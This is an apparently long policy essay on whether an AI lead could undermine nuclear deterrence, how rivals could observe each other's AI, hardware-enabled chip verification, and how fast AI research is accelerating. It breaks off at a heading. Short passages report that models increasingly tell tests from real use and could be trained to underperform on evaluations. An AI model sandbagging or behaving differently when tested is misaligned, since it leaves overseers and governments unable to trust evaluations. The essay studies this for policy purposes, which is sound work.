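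Geography makes some countries' submarines easier to find than others'. Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic, while American ones could sail straight into it. Russia and China can now protect submarines close to home with their own sensors, but an American lead in AI would probably threaten their fleets sooner than a Chinese lead would threaten the American fleet.

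AI is already better suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training software. Faster analysis matters because launchers move. One driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the leader learns its position every ten minutes, the area shrinks to about 310 square kilometres. Roads and hills make the real areas smaller. Speed helps the owner too, since a launcher that drives twice as fast has four times the area to hide in.

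A lagging state can respond without good AI by hanging netting over roads, building decoys and using tunnels. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that combining all the sensor data for a disarming strike may be impossible to compute, however good the computer. James Fearon relies on Geist's work in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and notes that decoys can make the problem harder. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go as far as Geist. A problem that is intractable in general can have easy cases, such as tracking a navy that repeats its patrol routes, so Geist's argument applies more to careful defenders than to careless ones.

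### Stopping the order or the missiles

An attacker could try to stop the order to use the weapons instead of finding them. The American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, and AI may find flaws in some of them that people have missed. Pimpale doubts that AI could take over a rival's warning system outright, but thinks AI could confuse or delay the people who rely on the system.

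An attacker could probably count only on delaying retaliation. As Fearon points out, networks recover, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before that happened. States can also isolate their most important systems from outside networks. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. An attacker cannot test its software on the real networks, because the victim might take the test for the start of a war.

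Attackers can counter missile defences with decoys, which usually cost less than interceptors, or with weapons that change course. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but would not stop Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to strike. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and Fearon observes that a country that cannot keep drugs out might not keep out a small bomb.

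### Would any leader take the risk?

The sceptics' most convincing point is that an attacker must be nearly certain about something it can never rehearse. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine officials telling a president that an AI system knows where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe the system had seen through every decoy, and then launch hundreds of nuclear weapons. One mistaken assumption, such as failing to recognise a type of decoy, could make many attacks fail together, so the true risk could be much greater than the averages in the table.

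Disarming several nuclear rivals is harder than disarming one. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disarm all other nuclear states at once without suffering unacceptable damage. If a leading power has a 90 percent chance of disarming each of three rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of disarming all three is about 73 percent.

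Some strategists think partial success can be enough. American policy has long aimed at limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who expects war anyway might accept odds that would be absurd in peacetime. Pimpale adds that accurate low-yield weapons might kill tens of thousands of people in the target country instead of tens of millions, which could make leaders less reluctant to use them.

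Speed is a more serious problem for the sceptics. Countermeasures take time, and Winter-Levy accepts that dangerous windows could open if AI improves faster than states adapt. A rival can see a leader launch satellites or build interceptors and start to respond, but it may not notice when the leader gets much better at analysing existing data. Such an advance seems the most worrying, especially for a state with a small arsenal of one type. The rival may also fear a breakthrough that has not happened, and take the same hasty precautions that made accidents more likely in the Cold War.

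On present evidence, a lead in AI is unlikely to give anyone a safe first strike against a nuclear power that has several kinds of forces and a few years to adapt. But supporters of a distributed AI world would want more protection than this provides. As Fearon puts it, nuclear weapons turn a war between great powers from a wrestling match into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weak state can outbid a strong one when its own survival is at stake, as North Korea does, but its threats over trade or a distant ally are hard to believe. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no company does. Everyone else needs a nuclear-armed protector or another way to retaliate.

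### Could AI itself be made survivable?

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A government could keep hundreds of copies in safes around the country, and these would survive an attack more reliably than any missile. But they would be harder than missiles to operate safely in peacetime, the first of Wohlstetter's hurdles for a retaliatory force, because a thief needs only one copy. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. They doubt that any lead will be large, partly because theft can help a lagging state keep up.

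Copies of an AI model are useless without chips and electricity. A state can spread its chips over many sites, but if it has 20 sites and an attack destroys 18, the remaining two could do only about a tenth of the original work, against a rival that still has all of its computing. Two surviving hydrogen bombs could destroy two cities no matter how many bombs the attacker had left, but the value of surviving AI depends on how strong the rival's AI is, and the lagging state was already behind.

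Dispersal also works better for running AI models than for training them. Chips that train a large model have to exchange data constantly, so distance slows them down, whereas each site can run a finished model on its own. A dispersed system might therefore keep existing AI working after an attack but be unable to develop anything better.

Hardened data centres would protect more computing in one place. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, lists hardening and concealment among the ways to make an attack on AI facilities look unlikely to succeed. But a site that uses 100 megawatts of electricity also gives off 100 megawatts of heat. Burying the chips still leaves the power lines and cooling equipment exposed, and an attacker can stop the computers by destroying those. Generators and stored fuel might keep part of a site running for days or weeks.

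If the attack cut communications, the surviving systems would have to wait for orders or follow standing instructions. Standing instructions would amount to an AI version of Perimeter. AI is clearly worse than a missile in a silo on this hurdle, because an AI system that could attack without human approval might do so by mistake or for reasons its owners never intended.

### What retaliation with AI would consist of

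A surviving AI force could attack power grids, banks and hospitals through their networks. It could also direct drones, if the state had built and hidden enough of them beforehand. The state could threaten to publish the weights of a powerful model, including a stolen one, which would end the leader's monopoly but also arm criminals. It could also sabotage the leader's own AI projects, which is the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Biological weapons would cause far greater harm, though probably to both sides.

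A lagging AI's chance of getting through a leader's defences depends on how widely the leader uses its advantage. In the earlier example of a system with ten flaws, an attacker that finds half of them has a 40 percent chance of breaking in if the defender finds and repairs 90 percent. If the leader's AI finds 99 percent and all of those are repaired, the chance falls to about 5 percent. A lagging state that tried 1,000 such systems would still expect to get into about 50, though probably not the ones it most wanted. If hospitals and power companies repair only half of the flaws the leader's AI finds, the attacker's chance of breaking into each of their systems rises to 95 percent.

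A lagging state could therefore do a good deal of damage while the leader's civilian networks remained poorly defended. But the threat of such attacks would be a weak deterrent. The attacks have to use flaws that the leader has not repaired, and if the leader closes half of them every month, a stock of 64 falls to one in six months. Missiles in silos decay far more slowly. The state also cannot prove that it has these weapons without revealing the flaws, which the leader could then repair. If it kept the weapons secret, they would deter no better than the hidden Soviet warheads in Cuba did.

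### Guaranteed access to a rival's AI

The leader could also give up part of its advantage before anyone has to retaliate. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with an extra processor that can prove what the chip has done and enforce rules about what it may do, inside a case that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The leader could send its best model to a rival's chips, perhaps for a price. The rival could then use the model in private for as long as it liked, without the leader being able to take it back, but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards.

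The chips might also block a new model from running until its developer had shared it, although this would probably require a trusted third party to hold a copy. Aarne and Petrie think states would more likely treat sharing as an obligation and enforce it by other means.

Shared access to a rival's model would narrow the gap without closing it, since a state with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies. If the model's safeguards stop it from attacking networks, the lagging state gets help with its economy and defences but no way to strike back. The lagging state also has to trust a model that it cannot inspect and that its rival trained.

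Rival blocs would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the blocs design it jointly, or that each build one of two security processors that must agree before the chip will work. They also suggest randomly testing perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If a cheat compromised 1,000 devices, the testers would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of them. But a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model, and random testing would almost always miss it, so seals and inspections would have to catch the tampering.

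A second version of the proposal comes closer to a second strike. Each bloc's chips would need an operating licence from the other bloc, so either could shut down much of the other's AI. Retaliation would mean refusing to renew a licence. The retaliating state would need to protect only a small secret key, which it could copy and hide, and it would have no defences to get past. A leader could escape by making chips without the licensing mechanism, but building enough of them would take time, and no country has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips. The worst failure would be a hidden flaw that let one side free its own chips while the other side's remained under control.

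Aarne and Petrie also consider a narrower promise, under which the leader keeps its advantage but agrees not to build anything that would undermine nuclear deterrence. The ABM Treaty did this for missile defence. But AI might produce a threat nobody thought to ban, and by then the lagging state would have much less power to object. A lagging state should therefore prefer to bargain early for shared access or licences, while the leader has a strong incentive to offer only the narrower promise.

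None of these arrangements exists yet, and all of them require the leader to accept limits while it is still ahead. Until one does, nuclear weapons are the only dependable second strike, and only for states that notice in time that their forces are becoming vulnerable. Copies of a model and scattered chips could help a defeated state recover if its rival left it alone long enough. Cyber retaliation could damage an attacker, but a leader that had used its advantage to repair its own country's networks might decide to accept the damage.

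## Can rivals see how capable each other's AI is?

A state that is falling behind in AI can protect its missiles, repair its networks or bargain for access only if it notices in time. Balancing depends on judging rivals accurately too, since a government that underestimates a rival arms too late, and one that imagines a threat arms needlessly and frightens a harmless rival. Hidden strength can also cause war directly, as Fearon argues in his account of private information. The United States and the Soviet Union began the Cold War knowing little about each other's forces and later learned to count them fairly well, so their experience is a good guide to what makes a rival's strength visible.

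### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and in February 1959 Khrushchev claimed to be mass-producing them. American analysts could not check this. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the analysts assumed that the Soviets would deploy the large missile they kept testing, the SS-6. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares the forecasts American intelligence agencies made around the start of 1960 with the numbers later analysis established.

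| Soviet intercontinental missile launchers | Actual number | Air Force forecast | Agencies' joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Some evidence suggested that the forecasts were too high. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet test launches between November 1958 and July 1959, but only 15 had taken place by August. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. One analyst estimated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found any trace of them. The Air Force replied that the Americans had not yet looked in the right places.

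In August 1960 the US Air Force, which owned the bombers and most of the missiles, forecast that the Soviets would have 700 launchers by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy forecast 200. Neither side could prove the other wrong, so each service could believe what suited it.

By then the Soviets had shot down a U-2, which ended the flights over their territory. The replacement was CORONA, a secret satellite that dropped its film back to Earth in a capsule. According to NRO's *CORONA*, a history by the agency that runs American spy satellites, twelve missions failed before the system worked. The first mission to return film, in August 1960, produced more of it than the whole U-2 programme and covered 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory. Over the next year, satellite pictures revealed the missile bases the Soviets were actually building. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for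 the Americans and British, also told them that the missile gap was a hoax.

In September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet long-range missile force to between 10 and 25 launchers (US State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The Air Force still thought there were about 50.

Satellites could settle the question because missile bases were large, took about two years to build and resembled the launch pads analysts had already seen at the test range. But the imaginary gap had already affected policy. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, and in March 1961 he asked Congress for money to speed up American missile programmes. Khrushchev's bluff stopped working a year before he sent missiles to Cuba.

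### Agreeing to be watched

The 1972 agreements gave each side the right to do this kind of spying. Alongside the ABM Treaty, the two governments signed the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Its text, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, allowed each side to check the other with "national technical means of verification", a discreet name for satellites, radars and other equipment that a state can use without entering its rival's territory. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's equipment and not to deliberately hide things from it, but they did not have to change how they already built and assembled missiles. The ABM Treaty contained the same promises.

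Satellite verification worked only for things that satellites could count. The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so the competition moved to warheads, which were harder to count.

### Why states refuse inspections

Inspectors on the ground could see much more than a satellite, but states have rarely let them in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse mainly because inspectors checking a base for banned weapons would also learn how to attack it. A deal has to allow enough inspection to catch cheating without leaving the inspected state exposed, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

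Suppose, in their model, that a deal to limit arms would save two states 10 in total, and that one of them can offer the other up to all of this as a reward for not arming. A secret weapons programme costs 1 a year and has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, which would be worth 60 to the cheater. Cheating for a year is therefore worth 5 on average (a tenth of 60, minus 1). The cheater is deterred only if it has at least a 50 percent chance of losing the reward of 10. A programme that succeeds becomes visible, which accounts for 10 percentage points. Monitoring must provide the other 40 by catching at least 44 percent of the programmes that have not yet succeeded (40 out of every 90).

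If satellites and spies would catch cheating 30 percent of the time and inspectors 70 percent, the deal needs inspectors. But what the inspectors learn could also help their own government in a war. If that information is worth 4 to the government, it will keep the deal only if it receives at least 4 more than before, which leaves 6 of the 10 saved to share. If the information is worth 12, no division of the 10 can satisfy both states, and the deal fails.

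Coe and Vaynman test this against several arms races. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and usually stood in the open, where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have checked for this. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

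The trade-off was at its worst in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. To verify that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden the weapons, which also guarded his life. The CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams while trying to organise his overthrow. When Saddam obstructed the inspections, American officials took this as evidence that he still had weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman think there would have been no war without the trade-off, but that is hard to know because some American officials wanted to remove Saddam anyway.

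Better design can ease the trade-off. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles small and mobile enough to evade satellites. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed much narrower checks, including a sensor at one factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device, which measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside.

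Sensors were probably only part of the reason for the INF Treaty. Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic political change, such as a new leader, can also make agreements possible, and Gorbachev took power between the failed talks and the successful ones.

### What a rival can see of AI

Data centres are the easiest part of AI development to watch. The largest use hundreds of megawatts, so they need power lines, substations and rows of cooling equipment, all visible in satellite photographs. Epoch AI, a research group, uses these photographs and public building permits to estimate how much power the biggest sites can draw. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site that draws 150 megawatts can run about 100,000 chips.

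Governments can also estimate how many chips exist, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones and the companies that sell them publish their revenue. They have more trouble following individual chips after the sale, since smugglers can move them through other countries. They also can't tell from a photograph whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

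Training methods leave no such traces. A better algorithm can be a few pages of code, and a company can use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Suppose one state has 100,000 chips and knows that its rival has exactly 50,000. The rival's methods could be anywhere from half to four times as efficient as the first state's. Its chips could then be equivalent to anywhere from 25,000 to 200,000 of the first state's, so the first state does not know whether it is far ahead or well behind.

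Spies can fill some of this gap, but not equally for every country. Security at American AI companies has been poor, which helps Chinese intelligence. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, but many of them publish their models, so Americans can examine the finished versions.

### Even the owner may not know

AI developers are often unsure what their own models can do, whereas Soviet engineers knew how far their missiles could fly. *Refining MAIM*, a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A finished model can also improve considerably with better tools or further training, so test results may soon be out of date.

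Tests are also reaching the limit of what they can measure. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it said its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. If two models are both above that limit, even the companies that own them might find it hard to tell which is more capable.

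Some models also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A developer could exploit this by training a model to do badly on tests, so a state might be able to make its AI look weaker than it is. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with nuclear arms control, where experts on both sides can repeat a physical measurement and agree on what it means. Researchers can't yet look inside an AI model and reach conclusions they would all accept.

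### Arnold's observability problem

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks these gaps seriously weaken the case for MAIM, the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. He argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the threat works only if states can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss an important new design and realise too late that China had won.

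False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and intelligence services correctly classify 90 percent of each kind. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the alarms would be false. If the services demanded more evidence before flagging a project, they would flag fewer harmless projects but miss more dangerous ones.

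Arnold's main example of a surprise is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It performed nearly as well as the best American models, and DeepSeek said it had cost far less to train. Officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. But a month earlier, DeepSeek had published a detailed account of the model R1 was built on, including how many chips it had used. The episode is therefore better evidence that governments overlook public information than that they can't get the information they need. It would be harder to judge the AI of a state that kept its methods secret.

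Arnold also thinks that spying could provoke a crisis, because an agent who watches a rival's progress looks just like one who is stealing its methods. A leading state that fears sabotage would have reason to hide its progress and make its AI look weak, whereas Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to look strong.

Dan Hendrycks, one of the three people who proposed MAIM, had given a partial answer before Arnold wrote. He argued that the most important project is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. He thought the fleet would probably take months to produce a superintelligence, and that rivals would notice. The MIRI essay questions this, arguing that waiting until such a fleet is running leaves almost no room for error. It also argues that research becomes automated gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act.

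The essay suggests watching for earlier, more visible signs, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. This would be much more practical, because satellites and trade records already cover both, but it would also mean giving up or delaying useful AI along with the dangerous kind. States that agreed to limit computing power would also probably compete over algorithms instead, as the superpowers competed over warheads after the Interim Agreement limited launchers.

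How much a state needs to know about its rivals' AI depends on the kind of order. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so it requires early and accurate information about the rival's research. A state that relies on a second strike mainly needs to know whether its own forces can survive. That is still difficult, but it doesn't require judging every model its rival trains.

### Proof from the chips themselves

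*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how the special AI chips that Aarne and Petrie propose for sharing models could also let a state prove things about its AI without admitting inspectors to its laboratories. Each chip sits in a sealed case with an extra processor that monitors everything going into or out of the chip. The processor uses a secret key to sign statements about the work the chip has done. The processors on many chips then combine their statements into a single claim, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train. A rival can check the signature to confirm the claim without learning the exact amount or anything about the training method. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases the key and can no longer sign anything.

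Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. A hundred thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach this limit in about 116 days. If one state stops training after 100 days, its chips could certify that the run stayed under the limit, and the other state would learn nothing else. This is the same solution as the sensor at the missile factory, and it addresses the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

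The chips could also prove roughly where they are. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted computer within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. In principle, chips could certify the results of a safety test or show that a developer used an approved training method, but these claims are much harder to make reliable. Petrie and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to stop a developer from training a model to underperform on tests, and that checking for such training without exposing other secrets would be very difficult. States would also struggle to list every dangerous ability in advance.

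A signed statement does not cover chips outside the system, and chips already in use lack these devices. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, with inspectors from rival blocs present in the factories that make the devices. Hardware-based verification would still depend on intelligence services to look for hidden sites. A few unregistered chips would not be enough to train the largest models, but a cheat would need fewer as training methods improved.

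No one has built the full system, but in April 2025 Petrie and colleagues identified some components. AI chips could already encrypt their work and prove some facts about their setup, though not yet for jobs spread over several chips. Amazon was developing network cards that would encrypt traffic between servers. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the chip company Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in.

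Getting the United States and China to trust the devices may be harder than building them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied installing any. Neither government is likely to stake its security on a device the other designed, so they would have to start designing a shared one well before they wanted to rely on it.

### What a government could judge in 2026

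A government with good satellites and spies could probably identify the leading AI powers by finding out which states and companies have the most computing power. It could probably also tell that one of them was planning a large expansion by spotting a very large new data centre under construction, and test any model that a rival had released.

The same government probably could not rank the leaders with any confidence. It would not know how efficient a rival's latest methods were, what its unreleased models could do, or whether its data centres were working on weapons. CORONA could correct the missile gap estimates because launchers were what mattered and cameras could count them. A government can count a rival's chips and still be wrong about its AI capability. If states tend to ally against a leader only once it is clearly dominant, as Levy and Thompson found in European history, they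 may struggle to agree that an AI leader has reached that point.

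## Does AI move too fast for rivals to balance?

Even a government that ranked its rivals correctly might need time to build weapons, find allies or negotiate limits, and the ranking could change before it finished. People who think AI moves too fast for this may mean different things. Power could pass from one rival to another too quickly for them to strike a deal. Rivals could lack the years that earlier powers took to build a stable order. Or leaders could have too little time to think in a crisis. These problems do not always occur together. Russia's growth worried Germany for years before 1914, but once mobilisation began, governments had only days to think.

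### How fast power shifts

An expected shift in power can create Fearon's commitment problem. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) works out how large the shift has to be.

Suppose two states must divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war now would decide who gets both. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning, so it expects 1.4 from fighting, ignoring for now what the war would destroy. To keep the peace, the rising state can hand over all of this year's prize. It can also promise a share of next year's, but by then it will be stronger and will give up only as much as the declining state could win by fighting then.

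If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5, peace can be worth up to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 to it. That is more than the 1.4 it expects from attacking now, so the rising state can offer it enough to prevent war. If the chance falls to 0.2, peace is worth at most 1.2, and the declining state attacks now, even though neither side has misjudged the other. It attacks whenever the drop is larger than 0.3.

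A smaller drop is enough when more years are at stake, because the declining state would suffer from its weakness for longer. The threshold is 0.15 with three yearly prizes and about 0.03 with ten.

The destruction that war causes has the opposite effect. In Powell's model, if war destroys a fraction *d* of what the states are fighting over, and they care a great deal about the future, war becomes certain once a sudden shift exceeds *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys a tenth, the threshold is about 0.11. If it destroys half, the threshold is 1, which no shift can exceed. A nuclear war would probably destroy more than half, so even a state in steep decline has little reason to start one. But a declining state that kept the peace would lose its independence if the rising state's AI eventually allowed it to destroy the declining state's missiles safely.

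In the model, war depends on the size of the shift in a single step, where a step is the time before the rising state can demand new terms. If the threshold is 0.11, a drop of 0.5 in one step brings war, while ten drops of 0.05 each stay below it.

Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, admits that the shifts in power his condition requires may look implausibly large, since states can usually make up some lost ground by spending more on arms. He thinks a third party could cause a large swing by changing sides, and points to evidence that civil wars are more likely to end after foreign support for one side changes. In AI, a country that makes advanced chips could cause a similar swing by cutting off supplies to one of two rivals.

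A deal over AI could also shift power. A state that agrees to switch off some of its chips will be weaker at the next round of talks and may have to concede more. According to Powell, Fearon found that this need not end in war if each small concession weakens the state only a little. The danger comes from a single concession that weakens it a lot, such as giving up a mountain pass that guards its border. Giving up computing power might be dangerous in the same way if a state needed some minimum amount to train competitive models. Nobody knows whether there is such a minimum.

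### How long an order takes to form

The other great powers took 21 years, from 1792 to 1813, to unite against France. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949. The two countries took another 23 years to reach the ABM Treaty.

The best-known measure of AI's pace is the length of task that models can complete, which METR tracks. It had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and some abilities were still growing exponentially in METR's update of 20 November 2026. At that rate, it would double twelve times in four years, the gap between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs. Models that could complete tasks that take a person one hour would then complete tasks that take 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

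This comparison makes AI look faster than it is, because equal multiples on METR's scale are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The scale also does not measure military power.

The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. For its November update, METR added tasks that require judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents the update, still concludes that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

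Rivals in AI are also much closer together than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1945. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Even a four-year lead in atomic weapons did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union. The Americans had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, and Stalin still felt able to blockade West Berlin.

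Estimates of the lag, however, compare released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three models Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 were still unreleased in early November. Rivals may have unreleased models too, so the true lag could be longer or shorter than estimated.

### Is a runaway lead beginning?

Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect even a short lead to widen once AI does most of the research. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". They also quote Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, because it might be the difference between roughly human-level AI and AI that is far better.

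Outsiders had little direct evidence about whether this had begun until Anthropic let METR interview its employees and review its internal data between August and October 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

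The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

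METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check these judgements.

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The document for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure was higher because METR included newer, unreleased models. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 in a few weeks is therefore poor evidence that progress sped up during those weeks.

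In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. After allowing for discoveries getting harder, Cotra arrives at roughly ten times the labour.

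That is close to the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls, though METR considered those polls very weak evidence. Cotra argues that better AI will further speed up researchers, who will then build better AI sooner, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

By the same arithmetic, going from double to four times the normal pace would take a much larger increase in labour. If better methods normally account for half of progress, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve three times as fast, which takes nine times the labour. Reaching four times the normal pace requires methods to improve seven times as fast, which takes 49 times the labour. AI would have to make researchers more than five times as productive again, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder. Progress would run away only if each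 round raised productivity by more than the next round required. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that finding.

Evidence from other companies points to slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the influential forecasts imply. Naam thinks benchmarks mislead because they favour tasks with clear-cut answers, whereas real work is messier.

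Four months is a short period, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has released less than OpenAI. The strongest evidence for a speed-up and the strongest evidence against it therefore come mostly from different companies. The two sets of evidence may also measure different things. AI could be greatly speeding up coding and experiments while helping little with choosing what to study, which would fit METR's results on judgement. A runaway would probably need AI to do both well.

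A constant lag between AI companies is weaker evidence of a stable balance than it seems, because a speed-up at every company could still widen the gap in ability between them. Suppose a follower does what the leader does, including doubling its pace, but seven months later. The lag stays at seven months, but the leader now makes in that time the progress that used to take fourteen, so the gap in ability has doubled. If only the leader speeds up, after a year the follower is behind by what used to be nineteen months of progress.

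Slower developers may soon speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who defended redacting details partly because they could show others how to go faster. If he is right, a competitor that learned Anthropic's methods could achieve much of the same speed-up.

### From better AI to greater power

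A lead in AI research threatens rivals only if the leader can turn it into weapons, wealth or control over networks. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects this to happen gradually. He thinks superintelligence will come from many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that neither the United States nor China faces a moment when the other is ahead in everything. He doubts that great intelligence alone can master fields such as biology and strategic decision-making, where causes interact and chance matters. In other fields, scientists still have to validate discoveries and factories have to make the products, which he thinks will often take years.

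METR's finding that models are much better at checkable tasks than at judgement supports Mazarr on unevenness. It supports him less on safety, because attacking computer networks is a checkable task, and a state could be dangerously ahead in cyberattacks alone. The doubling of pace at Anthropic also counts against his expectation of a slow transition, at least in software. His point about factories is stronger, because a faster research team doesn't immediately give a state more submarines or missile interceptors.

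Beliefs about the pace also matter, because in Powell's account a declining state attacks when it expects to decline. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most accounts suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. If so, neither government currently has the motive for a preventive attack. Mazarr accepts that this could change if one of them began to expect a sudden strategic defeat.

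### How long leaders would have to decide

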